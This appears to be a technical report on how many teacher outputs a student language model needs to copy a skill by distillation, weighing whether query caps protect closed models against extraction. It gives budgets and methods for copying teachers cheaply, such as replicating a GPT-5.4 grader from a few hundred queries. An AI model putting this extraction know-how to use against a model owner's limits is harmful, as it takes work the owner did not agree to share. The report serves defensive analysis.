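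The student did learn the entries when the training instead pushed it toward what the same teacher would write. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text also pushes the student in this direction, so it can transfer facts, but only those that appear in the text. A cap should therefore protect a large store of obscure facts better than a way of reasoning, because someone copying the facts has to get the teacher to state all of them, while someone copying a skill may need only enough examples to show how it works.

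Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) looked at questions that students had answered correctly before distillation and got wrong afterward. Fluent but false answers were most common on factual questions, and the students had also picked up their teachers' overconfidence.

Students can also imitate the surface of reasoning. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that distilled students wrote traces as long-winded as their teachers' without learning the purpose of that length. They seemed to treat length as a matter of style. This extends the 2023 finding about lists and confident tone to reasoning traces, although the students' gains in mathematics show that they can learn more than style from traces.

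### Single-task distillations in 2026

#### Legal summaries

In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to summarize Canadian court opinions. They needed the fewest examples of any project here. Two teachers, OpenAI's closed GPT-5-mini and the open Qwen3-14B, each wrote summaries of about 250 words for 1,000 opinions. They tested the trained models on 1,049 other opinions in which experts had marked the main arguments. The score, judged by another model, is roughly the percentage of those arguments' facts that a summary covers correctly.

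| Student's weights | Before training | 1,000 expert summaries | 1,000 from GPT-5-mini | 1,000 from Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 40.8 | 59.9 | 55.3 | 62.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 52.2 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 71.7 |
| 4 billion | 63.1 | 57.1 | 71.2 | 74.4 |
| 8 billion | 65.8 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 78.1 |

The teachers themselves scored 74.2 (GPT-5-mini) and 73.8 (Qwen3-14B), so the largest student matched one and passed the other.

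Most of the improvement came from the first ten summaries. With ten from Qwen3-14B, the 1.7-billion-weight student scored 65.2 or 68.3, depending on which opinions the team picked, and the 4-billion-weight student scored 72.0 or 73.5. Each of these scores reflects at least two-thirds of the gain from 1,000 summaries. Ten summaries from GPT-5-mini also helped significantly, but 100 gave worse results than ten. Adding Qwen3-14B's reasoning traces to its summaries raised scores by at most about one point.

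Ten summaries are too few to teach a model Canadian law, but the student only had to learn what to include, because the court opinion contains everything a summary needs. No practical limit on calls to the teacher would prevent someone from collecting ten summaries. After training on GPT-5-mini's summaries, the smallest student omitted 36% of the marked facts, down from 56%, but the share it got wrong rose from 10% to 14%. In a summary of a court opinion, the added errors may matter more than the reduced omissions.

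#### Grading other models' answers

In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to train student models with 1 to 2 billion weights to grade answers as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 do. They normally limited themselves to about 2,000 queries.

They got more comparisons from the same budget by asking the teacher only for scores from 1 to 10. If GPT-5.4 gives one answer an 8 and another a 6, the developer can treat the first as the preferred answer without making another call. Ten scored answers to the same question yield 45 such comparisons. Across the judges they tested, these comparisons matched the judge's direct choices about 89% of the time.

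On one set of prompts, a student with 1.7 billion parameters matched GPT-5.4's score exactly 38% of the time and came within one point 59% of the time. It agreed with GPT-5.4's choice between two answers 77% of the time, against 56% for a student trained on randomly chosen queries. For Claude, the simple method did slightly better on these choices, at 79% against 76%. When GPT-5.4 wrote out its reasoning before scoring, agreement on choices rose to 88%.

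With around 300 queries, the student still agreed with more than 70% of GPT-5.4's choices and came within a point of its score about half the time. (Each query may cover several answers, in which case the number of calls was higher.) A few hundred queries were thus enough to roughly copy the teacher's preferences, but the student was often off by two points or more, which makes it a poor replacement for GPT-5.4 as a judge.

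#### Filling in a fixed format

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) describes a task that looks easier: reading a web page and filling in a form with named fields. The developers trained a 1.7-billion-weight student on forms completed by a teacher, using a filtered part of a dataset of about 100,000 examples. On 2,714 test pages, the student had an F1 of 89% for field names, but its score for the contents of those fields was only 46%. The contents were on the page, so missing knowledge can't be the main reason for the low score. The student had learned the structure of the form much better than it had learned to read the page, and the distillation would have looked successful if the developers had tested only the structure.

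#### A procedure that a program can demonstrate

In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), the task was to try deleting each feature in a list and use an exact checker to see whether the deletion was allowed. The paper trained one small student model on 148 traces from a frontier Claude model and another on 148 traces from a simple algorithm that tests every feature in turn and adds a one-line reason for each.

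The student that learned from Claude scored between 36% and 53%, depending on the random seed, and the one that learned from the algorithm scored between 69% and 97%. The Claude-trained student finished 28 points behind Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same company that had received only an instruction. So 148 examples were enough to teach this skill when they came from the algorithm, but not when they came from Claude, the more capable teacher. A developer who can write such a procedure as a short program gets better training data from the program than from the closed model, and a cap on queries to the closed model doesn't affect the program.

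## Experiments that vary the number of examples

A sample-size curve shows how much of the student's score the developer would lose under a lower cap on examples, which a single success with N examples can't show. If the score climbs steeply all the way to N, a lower cap would reduce it a lot, and the owner can read the loss off the curve. If the score levels off well before N, the owner could lower the cap to that point without reducing the score. But a curve describes only one recipe and one student, and a better recipe could get more from the same number of examples.

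Few projects have measured how performance changes with the number of examples over a wide range. LIMA found no improvement over a 16-fold increase. s1 compared only two sizes, 1,000 and 59,000 traces, and its results on AIME were inconclusive. The most detailed measurements come from OpenThoughts, a project run by researchers at more than a dozen universities and companies, including Bespoke Labs.

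### How OpenThoughts tested its recipe

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) describe more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. In the main series, they trained the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 31,600 examples each time, which is halfway between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. They varied one step of the recipe at a time and picked a winner before moving on to the next. They scored each version by its average on eight tests in mathematics, programming and science, and held back four more tests until the recipe was finished. R1 was the default teacher, and having it answer one set of 31,600 questions cost about $300.

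| Step | Subject of the training data | Better option (average score, %) | Worse option (average score, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Programming | Code-golf puzzles from Stack Exchange (38.8) | A set of database questions (21.6) |
| Number of sources | Programming | The best two (41.3) | The best sixteen (36.4) |
| Selection of questions | Mathematics | Those that drew the longest replies from GPT-4.1-mini (41.9) | Those favored by a simple text classifier (35.6) |
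| Answers per question | Science | Sixteen (36.2) | One (35.0) |
| Selection of answers | Mathematics | Random (41.6) | Those that a GPT model judged correct (40.0) |
| Teacher | Programming | QwQ-32B (44.2) | R1 (42.3) |

Most of these averages have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the gap for answers per question is close to noise. The large gaps all come from how the questions were chosen, and a developer can choose questions with cheap models before sending anything to the teacher.

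With 16 teacher answers to each question, 31,600 examples need only about 2,000 questions, and the students did about as well as those that saw each question once. The final dataset of 1.2 million examples uses roughly 75,000 questions. A shortage of good questions therefore doesn't protect a teacher much from distillation, although every repeated answer still requires a call to the teacher.

To test answer filters, the team generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. No filter clearly beat training on everything, so the final recipe keeps every answer. Each kept example therefore takes about one teacher call, compared with 234 for each kept SWE-Gym trajectory, and the number of examples on the curve is roughly the number of calls. Filtering may still help larger students. With an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, removing unverified answers raised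 a 32-billion-parameter student's average from 62.1% to 64.5% but lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's from 45.0% to 41.9%.

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored about 9 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 22 points higher on a collection of Indian engineering entrance questions. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Law*, found the same ranking with a larger student. They had each teacher answer s1's 1,000 questions once and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on each set of answers. The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 17.5% to 57.1% with R1's answers and to 67.5% with QwQ's. Among students with no earlier reasoning distillation, 67.5% is the best AIME result so far in this report from about 1,000 teacher calls.

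Changing the teacher doesn't always matter this much. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that the result rose only from 80.6% to 81.0% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and everything else stayed the same. The two versions come from the same developer and may simply write similar answers.

 The two versions come from the same developer and may simply write similar answers.

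### From 1,000 examples to a million

Suppose that a student's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples:

$$S(N) = a + b \log_{10} N$$

Each tenfold increase then adds the same number of points, $b$. Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples there are three tenfold increases. With a limit of $C$ examples, the developer keeps this share of the gain made above the 1,000-example level:

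$$\frac{S(C) - S(1{,}000)}{S(1{,}000{,}000) - S(1{,}000)} = \frac{\log_{10} C - 3}{3}$$

For $C$ = 10,000, the share of the gain that remains is (4 − 3)/3, or one third. For $C$ = 100,000, it is two thirds. So a cap that cuts the data by 99% removes only two thirds of the gain, which is why caps work poorly against a logarithmic curve unless they are very low.

Guha and colleagues give exact scores for one test, an older set of 511 LiveCodeBench problems. The last two columns compare the measured share of the gain with the straight line.

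| Kept examples | Score (%) | Share of the gain above 1,000 examples (%) | Share on a straight line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,160 | 32.6 | 31 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 40.0 | 53 | 33 |
| 31,600 | 46.1 | 72 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 43.5 | 64 | 67 |
| 316,000 | 48.0 | 78 | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |

At 10,000 examples the student had made about half of the gain, compared with a third if the gain had grown in a straight line. The student improved faster at first and more slowly later, so on this measure a cap of 10,000 examples would protect less than the straight-line calculation suggests.

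The answer depends on the baseline, though. Without any training, the student scored 36.2% on these problems, so training on 1,000 or 3,160 examples made it worse. The untrained score is the more sensible baseline, because a developer would not use a student that training had made worse. From that baseline, 10,000 examples added 3.8 of a possible 19.2 points, or a fifth.

The curve also dips at 100,000 examples. Scores fell only on easy problems and kept rising on medium and hard ones, and repeating the training and testing did not fully explain the drop. At that size, the team switched to training settings tuned for large datasets, which doubled the learning rate, and this may have contributed. The top of the curve is also uncertain. The finished model, trained on 1.2 million examples, scored 64.5% on the same test, and the extra 200,000 examples are unlikely to account for the nine-point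 difference.

Other experiments in the paper provide a few points for other tests with the same student and dataset:

| Kept examples | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench, older set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

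With 12,000 examples, the student made 69% of its total gain on MATH-500 and 72% on GPQA Diamond, but only 35% on AIME and 16% on LiveCodeBench. Capping teacher outputs at that number could therefore prevent most of the gain on some skills but little of it on others. The last twelvefold increase in examples still added 15 points on AIME, but it barely changed the score on MATH-500. A teacher model's owner who tested a cap only on easier problems would conclude that it was useless.

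*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a 32-billion-weight student trained on 50 to 20,000 traces. Its accuracy on hard questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of traces. When the comparison included two OpenThoughts models, trained on about 114,000 and a million traces, accuracy leveled off at around 65%. Those two models used different data, so the plateau could be due to the training recipes or to a limit of the student.

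A student can also score higher with fewer examples if they come from a better recipe. Guha and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-weight student on 12,000 of their own examples and, separately, on another public dataset of 1.4 million. It scored 34.0% on AIME 2024 with the smaller set and 28.3% with the larger one, although the larger set gave better results on the other three tests in the table.

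Gains on one narrow legal task seem to have leveled off within a few thousand calls to the teacher, R1. The student had to classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, and scored 27.1% before training. It reached 82.0% with 5,440 calls, one per opinion, with wrong answers removed, and 82.8% with 10,000 calls, five for each of 2,000 opinions. The student outscored R1, which got 73.9%, even without the expert labels used for filtering. When the team instead kept the answers that agreed with R1's majority verdict, the student scored 81.9%.

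### The finished model against DeepSeek's

The finished model, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% over all twelve tests, compared with 42.9% for the 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples. It scored 69.0% to the student's 51.3% on AIME 2024, 53.3% to 38.0% on AIME 2025, and 51.7% to 34.5% on a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems. The gap on MATH-500 was only two points.

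The reported gap on GPQA Diamond, 53.7% to 33.2%, is doubtful. In another experiment in the same paper, DeepSeek's student averaged 48.8% over 43 runs of that test, close to the 49.1% that DeepSeek reported. Replacing the 33.2% with either figure would reduce the overall lead from 12.4 points to about 11.

Having 1.5 times as many examples explains little of this lead. On the straight line above, a tenfold increase in examples adds 11 points on LiveCodeBench, so a 1.5-fold increase would add about 2. The questions, the teacher and the different starting model probably account for most of the rest.

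### Attempts to get more from fewer calls

#### NTele-R1-32B: starting from a distilled student

Wu and colleagues wanted to use under 1,000 examples to beat the score usually expected from that much data. They started with s1's questions and QwQ's answers, then removed wrong answers and questions that the student could already solve reliably. For each remaining question, they kept several answers that differed as much as possible, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into another. The resulting model was NTele-R1-32B.

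| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65.6 | 53.5 |
| All of QwQ's answers | 1,000 | 79.6 | 73.2 |
| Correct answers only | 830 | 80.0 | 75.2 |
| Correct answers to hard questions | 237 | 79.4 | 72.3 |
| Several varied answers to those questions | 965 | 81.9 | 77.3 |

The main qualification is that the student in the first row, DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight distilled model, had already learned from 800,000 examples. The 965 new ones improved a model that could already reason. When Wu and colleagues trained an undistilled student on 1,000 of QwQ's answers, it reached 67.5%, about what the distilled student scored before its new training.

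With 237 examples, the student achieved about 85% of the largest gain on AIME 2024 and 79% on AIME 2025. It started from a DeepSeek model already distilled on 800,000 examples. That starting point is realistic when considering a cap on teacher outputs, because anyone can download the model, and the examples behind it don't count against a limit on some other teacher. A cap would therefore have to fall as open models improve. The team made more than 237 calls, because it sampled answers to all 1,000 questions before filtering and ran trial distillations to choose among teachers.

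The benefit of the varied answers is less certain. It was 2.5 points on AIME 2024, which is less than one question, and 5 points on AIME 2025.

#### Distribution-aligned distillation

Yan and colleagues, whose 4-billion-weight student reached 88.5% on AIME 2024 with 448,000 examples, changed how they collected and used the teacher's answers in three ways:

- They trained first on answers sampled at a low temperature, which are more uniform and easier to learn, and then on more varied ones.
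- They favored answers to which the teacher gave a high probability and the student a low one, since these had the most to teach.
- At the end, they had the student begin some answers and the teacher finish them, so that the student learned to continue from its own writing.

The student also scored 83.3% on AIME 2025 and 68.4% on GPQA Diamond, well above OpenThinker3-7B, which was trained on almost three times as many examples. But the student started from a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so the comparison can't show how much the three changes contributed. The second change requires the teacher's probabilities, which the team could get only because the teacher, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is an open model.

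#### BRIDGE: a fixed budget of calls

Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *BRIDGE*, limited the number of calls to a closed teacher, as its owner would. They used all of those calls to train an assistant, an open model with 7 billion weights that they could run themselves. The assistant then answered every question in the dataset, and they trained much smaller students on its answers without calling the teacher again.

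Two measures together determined which questions went to GPT-4, the teacher: how badly the assistant did on a question and how different the question was from a few already chosen. GPT-4 answered each selected question once, with its reasoning. The default budget covered 10% of the questions.

| Task | Assistant before (%) | Assistant after (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical codes and concepts | 58.0 | 86.1 | 94.3 |
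| Professional law | 52.0 | 65.8 | 87.7 |
| Classifying central-bank statements | 55.3 | 70.8 | 71.0 |

On the medical task, a 10% budget was enough for most of the improvement, and raising the budget from 20% to 70% added only about 4 points. The other two datasets have about 1,500 and 1,000 questions, so 10% is roughly 150 and 100 calls. If those figures are right, about 100 calls were enough to match GPT-4 at classifying central-bank statements.

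The size of the gain on law is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the assistant's starting score as 58.0%, which would cut the gain from 14 points to 8. The method also requires a known correct answer for each question. Training the assistant on all of those answers alone raised its law score by just over one point, so most of the benefit seems to have come from GPT-4's reasoning.

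The small students, with 350 to 560 million weights, are much less impressive. Le and colleagues report relative improvements of 23% to 41%, but the students trained by this assistant scored only 31% to 36% on the medical questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. An owner should worry more about the assistant, because it had already acquired much of the skill before it was used to train the students.

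### A benchmark where more calls did not help

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, the October 2026 benchmark, tested four ways of copying a teacher with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 calls. Only one improved steadily as the number of calls grew, by a total of 0.6 points. Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers averaged 60.7%, 61.1% and 60.5%.

This seems to contradict OpenThoughts, but the experiments differ in almost every way that matters:

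- **Questions.** General chat requests made up 80% of the prompts, and mathematics only about 6%. OpenThoughts used nothing but mathematics, programming and science.
- **Tests.** Five of the six tests were multiple-choice, scored by which option the student found most probable, so the student had no chance to reason in writing.
- **Student.** The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the student Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. There may have been little left to gain from ordinary chat answers.
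- **Training.** The benchmark trained only a small set of added weights and did not tune the settings for each budget. With plain fine-tuning, 100 examples allowed about three adjustments to those weights, so that student was probably almost unchanged. At 10,000 examples, the student began to repeat itself heavily, which suggests a problem with the training.

Answer length may matter most. The benchmark's teacher did not write long reasoning traces and was limited to 1,536 tokens per answer, while traces in the OpenThoughts dataset averaged about 11,600. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared the two kinds of data directly, using Llama-3.1-8B as the student. When trained on short answers, the student scored below 55% on MATH-500, and increasing the data from about 0.25 to 1.5 billion tokens added only 3 points. With long traces, it passed 70% and was still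 improving at 3.5 billion tokens.

Guha and colleagues found something similar when they dropped every trace longer than 2,048 tokens from their 12,000 examples. The student then scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 and 70.2% on MATH-500, almost exactly its scores without training. Dropping the long traces also left fewer examples, so length may not be the whole reason. Even so, a developer limited to short answers might gain little in mathematics from more teacher calls, while one who can collect full traces would have good reason to use every call available.

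## Why a few examples can be enough, and how firm the results are

Training on a thousand reasoning traces can raise the AIME score of a student with 32 billion weights from about 25% to more than 50%. A thousand traces are far too little text to teach competition mathematics to a model that doesn't know any. The usual explanation is elicitation, in which the student already learned the mathematics in pretraining and learns from the traces to use it by working at length and checking its steps. The alternative is acquisition, in which the student gains an ability it lacked. A low query cap would do little to prevent elicitation, which may need only a few hundred examples, but it could limit acquisition, which probably needs many more.

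Ye and colleagues, who built LIMO, state the elicitation account most clearly. They argue that the number of examples needed depends on how much of the subject the student learned in pretraining and how well the examples demonstrate the process of solving a problem, not on the difficulty of the task. If they are right, the same examples should help a student with weaker pretraining much less.

### The same examples on an older student

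To check this, Ye and colleagues trained two Qwen models on LIMO's 800 examples. Both have 32 billion weights and the same architecture, but the newer one, Qwen2.5, had better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code.

| Student | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, before training | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5, after training | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen1.5, after training | 9.2 | 65.2 |

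Even after training, the older model scored lower on both tests than the newer one had before training. The 800 examples could not make up for what the older model had missed. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the two models had also been fine-tuned differently before LIMO's team got them, but it is hard to attribute a 54-point gap on AIME to that difference.

The newer student needed fewer than 800 examples. Trained on the 400 that Ye and colleagues' formula ranked highest out of 2,125, it scored 57.5% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH-500. With 2,000 examples it scored 69.6% and 95.8%, so the first 400 brought 41 of the 53 points it gained on AIME. A random 400 might have done less well.

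In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found a similar contrast on GSM8K. A student that already had the skill stopped improving after 100 examples, while one that lacked it kept improving, with gains of 7.5 points at 1,000 examples, 10.4 at 3,000 and 15.9 at 10,000.

### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

If traces mainly demonstrate a way of working, mistakes in them should do little harm as long as the steps follow from one another. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. The group, which overlaps with the Sky-T1 team, took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in several ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version of the set.

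Some versions had wrong content. In one, the team replaced the correct traces with an equal number that ended in wrong answers. In others, a program replaced some of the digits with random ones, which can produce lines like "1+1=3". To damage the structure instead, the team had another model split each trace into steps, then deleted steps, shuffled them, or swapped in steps from other problems. They did not change the write-up that followed the reasoning.

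| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 84.8 | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 40.0 | 89.2 | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 30.0 | 88.6 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 85.6 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 81.8 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 79.2 | 49.5 |
| All steps from other problems | 10.0 | 77.0 | 44.5 |

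The other two tests in the average are AMC 2023, an easier contest with 40 questions, and OlympiadBench, a larger set of olympiad problems. The paper reports an average of 56.7% without training, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.

Students trained on traces with wrong answers still gained 8.9 points, compared with 12.1 for correct traces, and most of the difference comes from three AIME questions. Shuffled traces produced a gain of only 1.9 points. The student trained on them began more than 92% of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider, so it had learned the words used in checking without learning to check. Content does matter once it is corrupted enough, as the result with all digits random shows, and a trace with a wrong answer can still contain much sound mathematics. But a model owner who let errors into the visible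 reasoning would gain little protection against distillation.

Two further results from the same paper suggest elicitation. Training fewer than 5% of the weights worked about as well as training all of them, although earlier studies had found such limited training poor at adding knowledge. The team also let several untrained students try each OlympiadBench problem up to 128 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Given 2 to 16 attempts, the untrained students did as well as they did in one attempt after fine-tuning on 17,000 traces. Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10% even with eight attempts, and it was one of the students that gained least from training. So the traces seem to have made students reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

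*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites the most extreme result of this kind, an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. Ten corrupted examples are very unlikely to have taught the model any mathematics.

### Small students and long traces

Long traces from a strong teacher can be unsuitable for training a small student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) had two teachers answer the 7,500 training questions of MATH. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces, often reconsidering earlier steps, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short, direct solutions. The team trained ten students on each set and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests.

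| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces (%) | Short solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Llama students also went from learning better from short solutions at 3 billion weights to learning better from long traces at 8 billion. Size was not the only factor, though. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model that specializes in mathematics had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size, which again suggests that a student needs to know the subject before long traces help. Training the 3-billion-weight student on a mix of one part long traces to four parts short solutions raised its score to 45.9%, higher than training on either kind alone.

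Small students may need more data or more training. Li, Yue and colleagues made only two passes through their examples, whereas LIMO's team made 15, and Yu and colleagues cite studies in which too few passes badly hurt this kind of training. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, used far more examples and got the opposite result. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers, had other models shorten them to 9–21% of their length, and trained students on the full and shortened versions. Every student scored higher with full traces. Even one with 0.8 billion weights scored 2 to 6 points higher with them than with the better of the two shortened sets.

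The two experiments measure different things, since most of Griot and colleagues' questions were multiple-choice and many were medical. A rewritten trace also differs from a short solution that a teacher wrote directly. But DeepSeek's smallest distilled student, with 1.5 billion weights, also did well after 800,000 examples. A small student can evidently learn from hundreds of thousands of long traces, so a cap in the low thousands would restrict it much more than a large student.

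### Large gains from a single problem, with no teacher

If the student already has the ability, a developer might be able to bring it out without a teacher's answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this using only one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Their student was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with mathematical pretraining but no instruction-following training. It attempted the problem repeatedly, and training reinforced the attempts that reached the stated answer.

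Training on the best single problem raised the student's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%. Another single problem, which asks how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail, worked almost as well. The student could already reliably do every step of it except the final cube root, and the stated answer was slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7.

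Although the student trained on only one problem, it made 1,024 attempts per step for up to 2,000 steps, or about two million attempts. The student generated all of them, so a cap on teacher outputs would not have affected them.

Much of the gain had little to do with learning mathematics. The untrained student sometimes failed to finish an answer properly. On one MATH-500 problem, for example, it repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave a result. Wang and colleagues found that for some training problems, most of the improvement may have come from fixing the format. In one control run, they removed the reward, so the student had no information about which attempts were right, and only pushed it toward more varied output. It still reached 63.4% on MATH-500, about 27 points above its starting score.

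Other students gained much less. Training on one problem raised the six-test average of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 17.5% to 19.0%, and that of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a version of the main student that Qwen's developers had already fine-tuned, from 35.6% to 37.1%. The fine-tuned version started almost exactly where the main student finished, so one problem had brought out roughly as much of the main student's ability as ordinary fine-tuning had.

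*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. Neither paper shows that this method can give the student an ability it lacks. When Wang and colleagues used a problem that was too hard for the student, the student hardly ever earned a reward, and its MATH-500 score rose by only 9 points. A developer who wants a skill that open models don't have will often face the same problem, and a teacher's answers are then very useful.

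### How uncertain a score on 30 questions is

Most of the famous small numbers rest on AIME 2024. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a score of 57% on 30 questions,

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{30}} = \sqrt{0.00817} \approx 0.090$$

or about 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 39% to 75%. This treats the 30 questions as a sample of all the questions the contest might have asked.

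The standard error of a gain combines the standard errors before and after training. For s1, which went from 26.7% to 50.0%, these are 8.1 and 9.1 points, so the standard error of the gain is $\sqrt{8.1^2 + 9.1^2} \approx 12.2$ points.

| Result | Test | Gain (points) | Standard error of the gain | Gain divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 12.2 | 1.9 |
| s1.1 | AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 12.1 | 2.5 |
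| LIMO, second version | AIME 2024 | 46.8 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| s1 | MATH-500 | 8.6 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| LIMO, second version | MATH-500 | 16.2 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

Researchers usually take a difference seriously when it is at least about twice its standard error, so the original s1 result on AIME is borderline by itself. The calculation is a little too strict, because the student model answered the same questions both times and some of the error cancels. The gains on MATH-500 are smaller but much more certain. By the same calculation, the two-question gap between LIMO and s1.1 on AIME has a standard error of nearly 13 points.

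### How the small-sample models did when others tested them

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the noise in test scores and re-tested many published models under the same conditions. Across repeated runs of a single model, scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and AIME 2024 was among the noisiest tests. Moving a model to different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. The 7-billion-weight version of s1.1 scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. They recommend at least ten runs for a test as small as AIME.

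Their re-tests include four students, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but on different numbers of traces. The AIME scores are averages over ten runs.

| Student | Traces | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 84.7 |
| OpenThinker | about 114,000 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |
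| OpenThinker2 | about a million | 53.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 |

The small-sample results held up in that every student improved on every test in the table. Bespoke Labs had reported 20.0% on AIME 2024 for its small student, almost the same as the re-test. But with 1,000 traces, the 7-billion-weight student went only from about four correct answers on AIME 2024 to six, while the 32-billion-weight version gained nine. The smaller student needed about a million traces to pass 50%. OpenThinker2's drop on MATH-500 is odd, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that its developers selected data that suited the tests they planned to report.

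Reinforcement learning did worse in the re-tests. LIMR, a project that had cut its training problems to a sixth of the original set, raised its student's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, but the student's score on AIME 2025 fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw this pattern in several such models and interpreted it as overfitting to the older test. They did not re-test the models trained on a single problem, whose gains on AIME 2025 were also small. Training on the best single problem raised the student's score from 4.6% to 10.8%, a gain of fewer than two questions.

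These re-tests only cover models of up to 7 billion weights, which leaves out the best-known results. Other teams have repeated some of those. Wu and colleagues' repeat of s1.1 scored within half a point of the original on AIME 2024. Li, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on Bespoke Labs' 17,000 examples and got 56.7%, compared with Bespoke Labs' 63.3%. The two scores differ by two questions, and both are far above the model's score before this training.

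### Test questions that the student had already seen

Nearly all of the striking results use Qwen2.5 as the student, and its pretraining data may have included some of the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that pretraining on huge amounts of web text left Qwen2.5 open to contamination on MATH-500, AMC and AIME, and that results on those tests may be unreliable. The paper was prompted by reinforcement learning methods that seemed to work with little supervision, or even with random rewards, but mostly on Qwen2.5 and seldom on models such as Llama. To avoid contamination, it introduces a generator of arithmetic problems of any length that cannot have been in any model's training data.

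Contamination would undermine the elicitation account. If the student had memorized solutions to the test problems in pretraining, a few examples might teach it to retrieve them. This would look like better reasoning, but the student would do no better on new problems.

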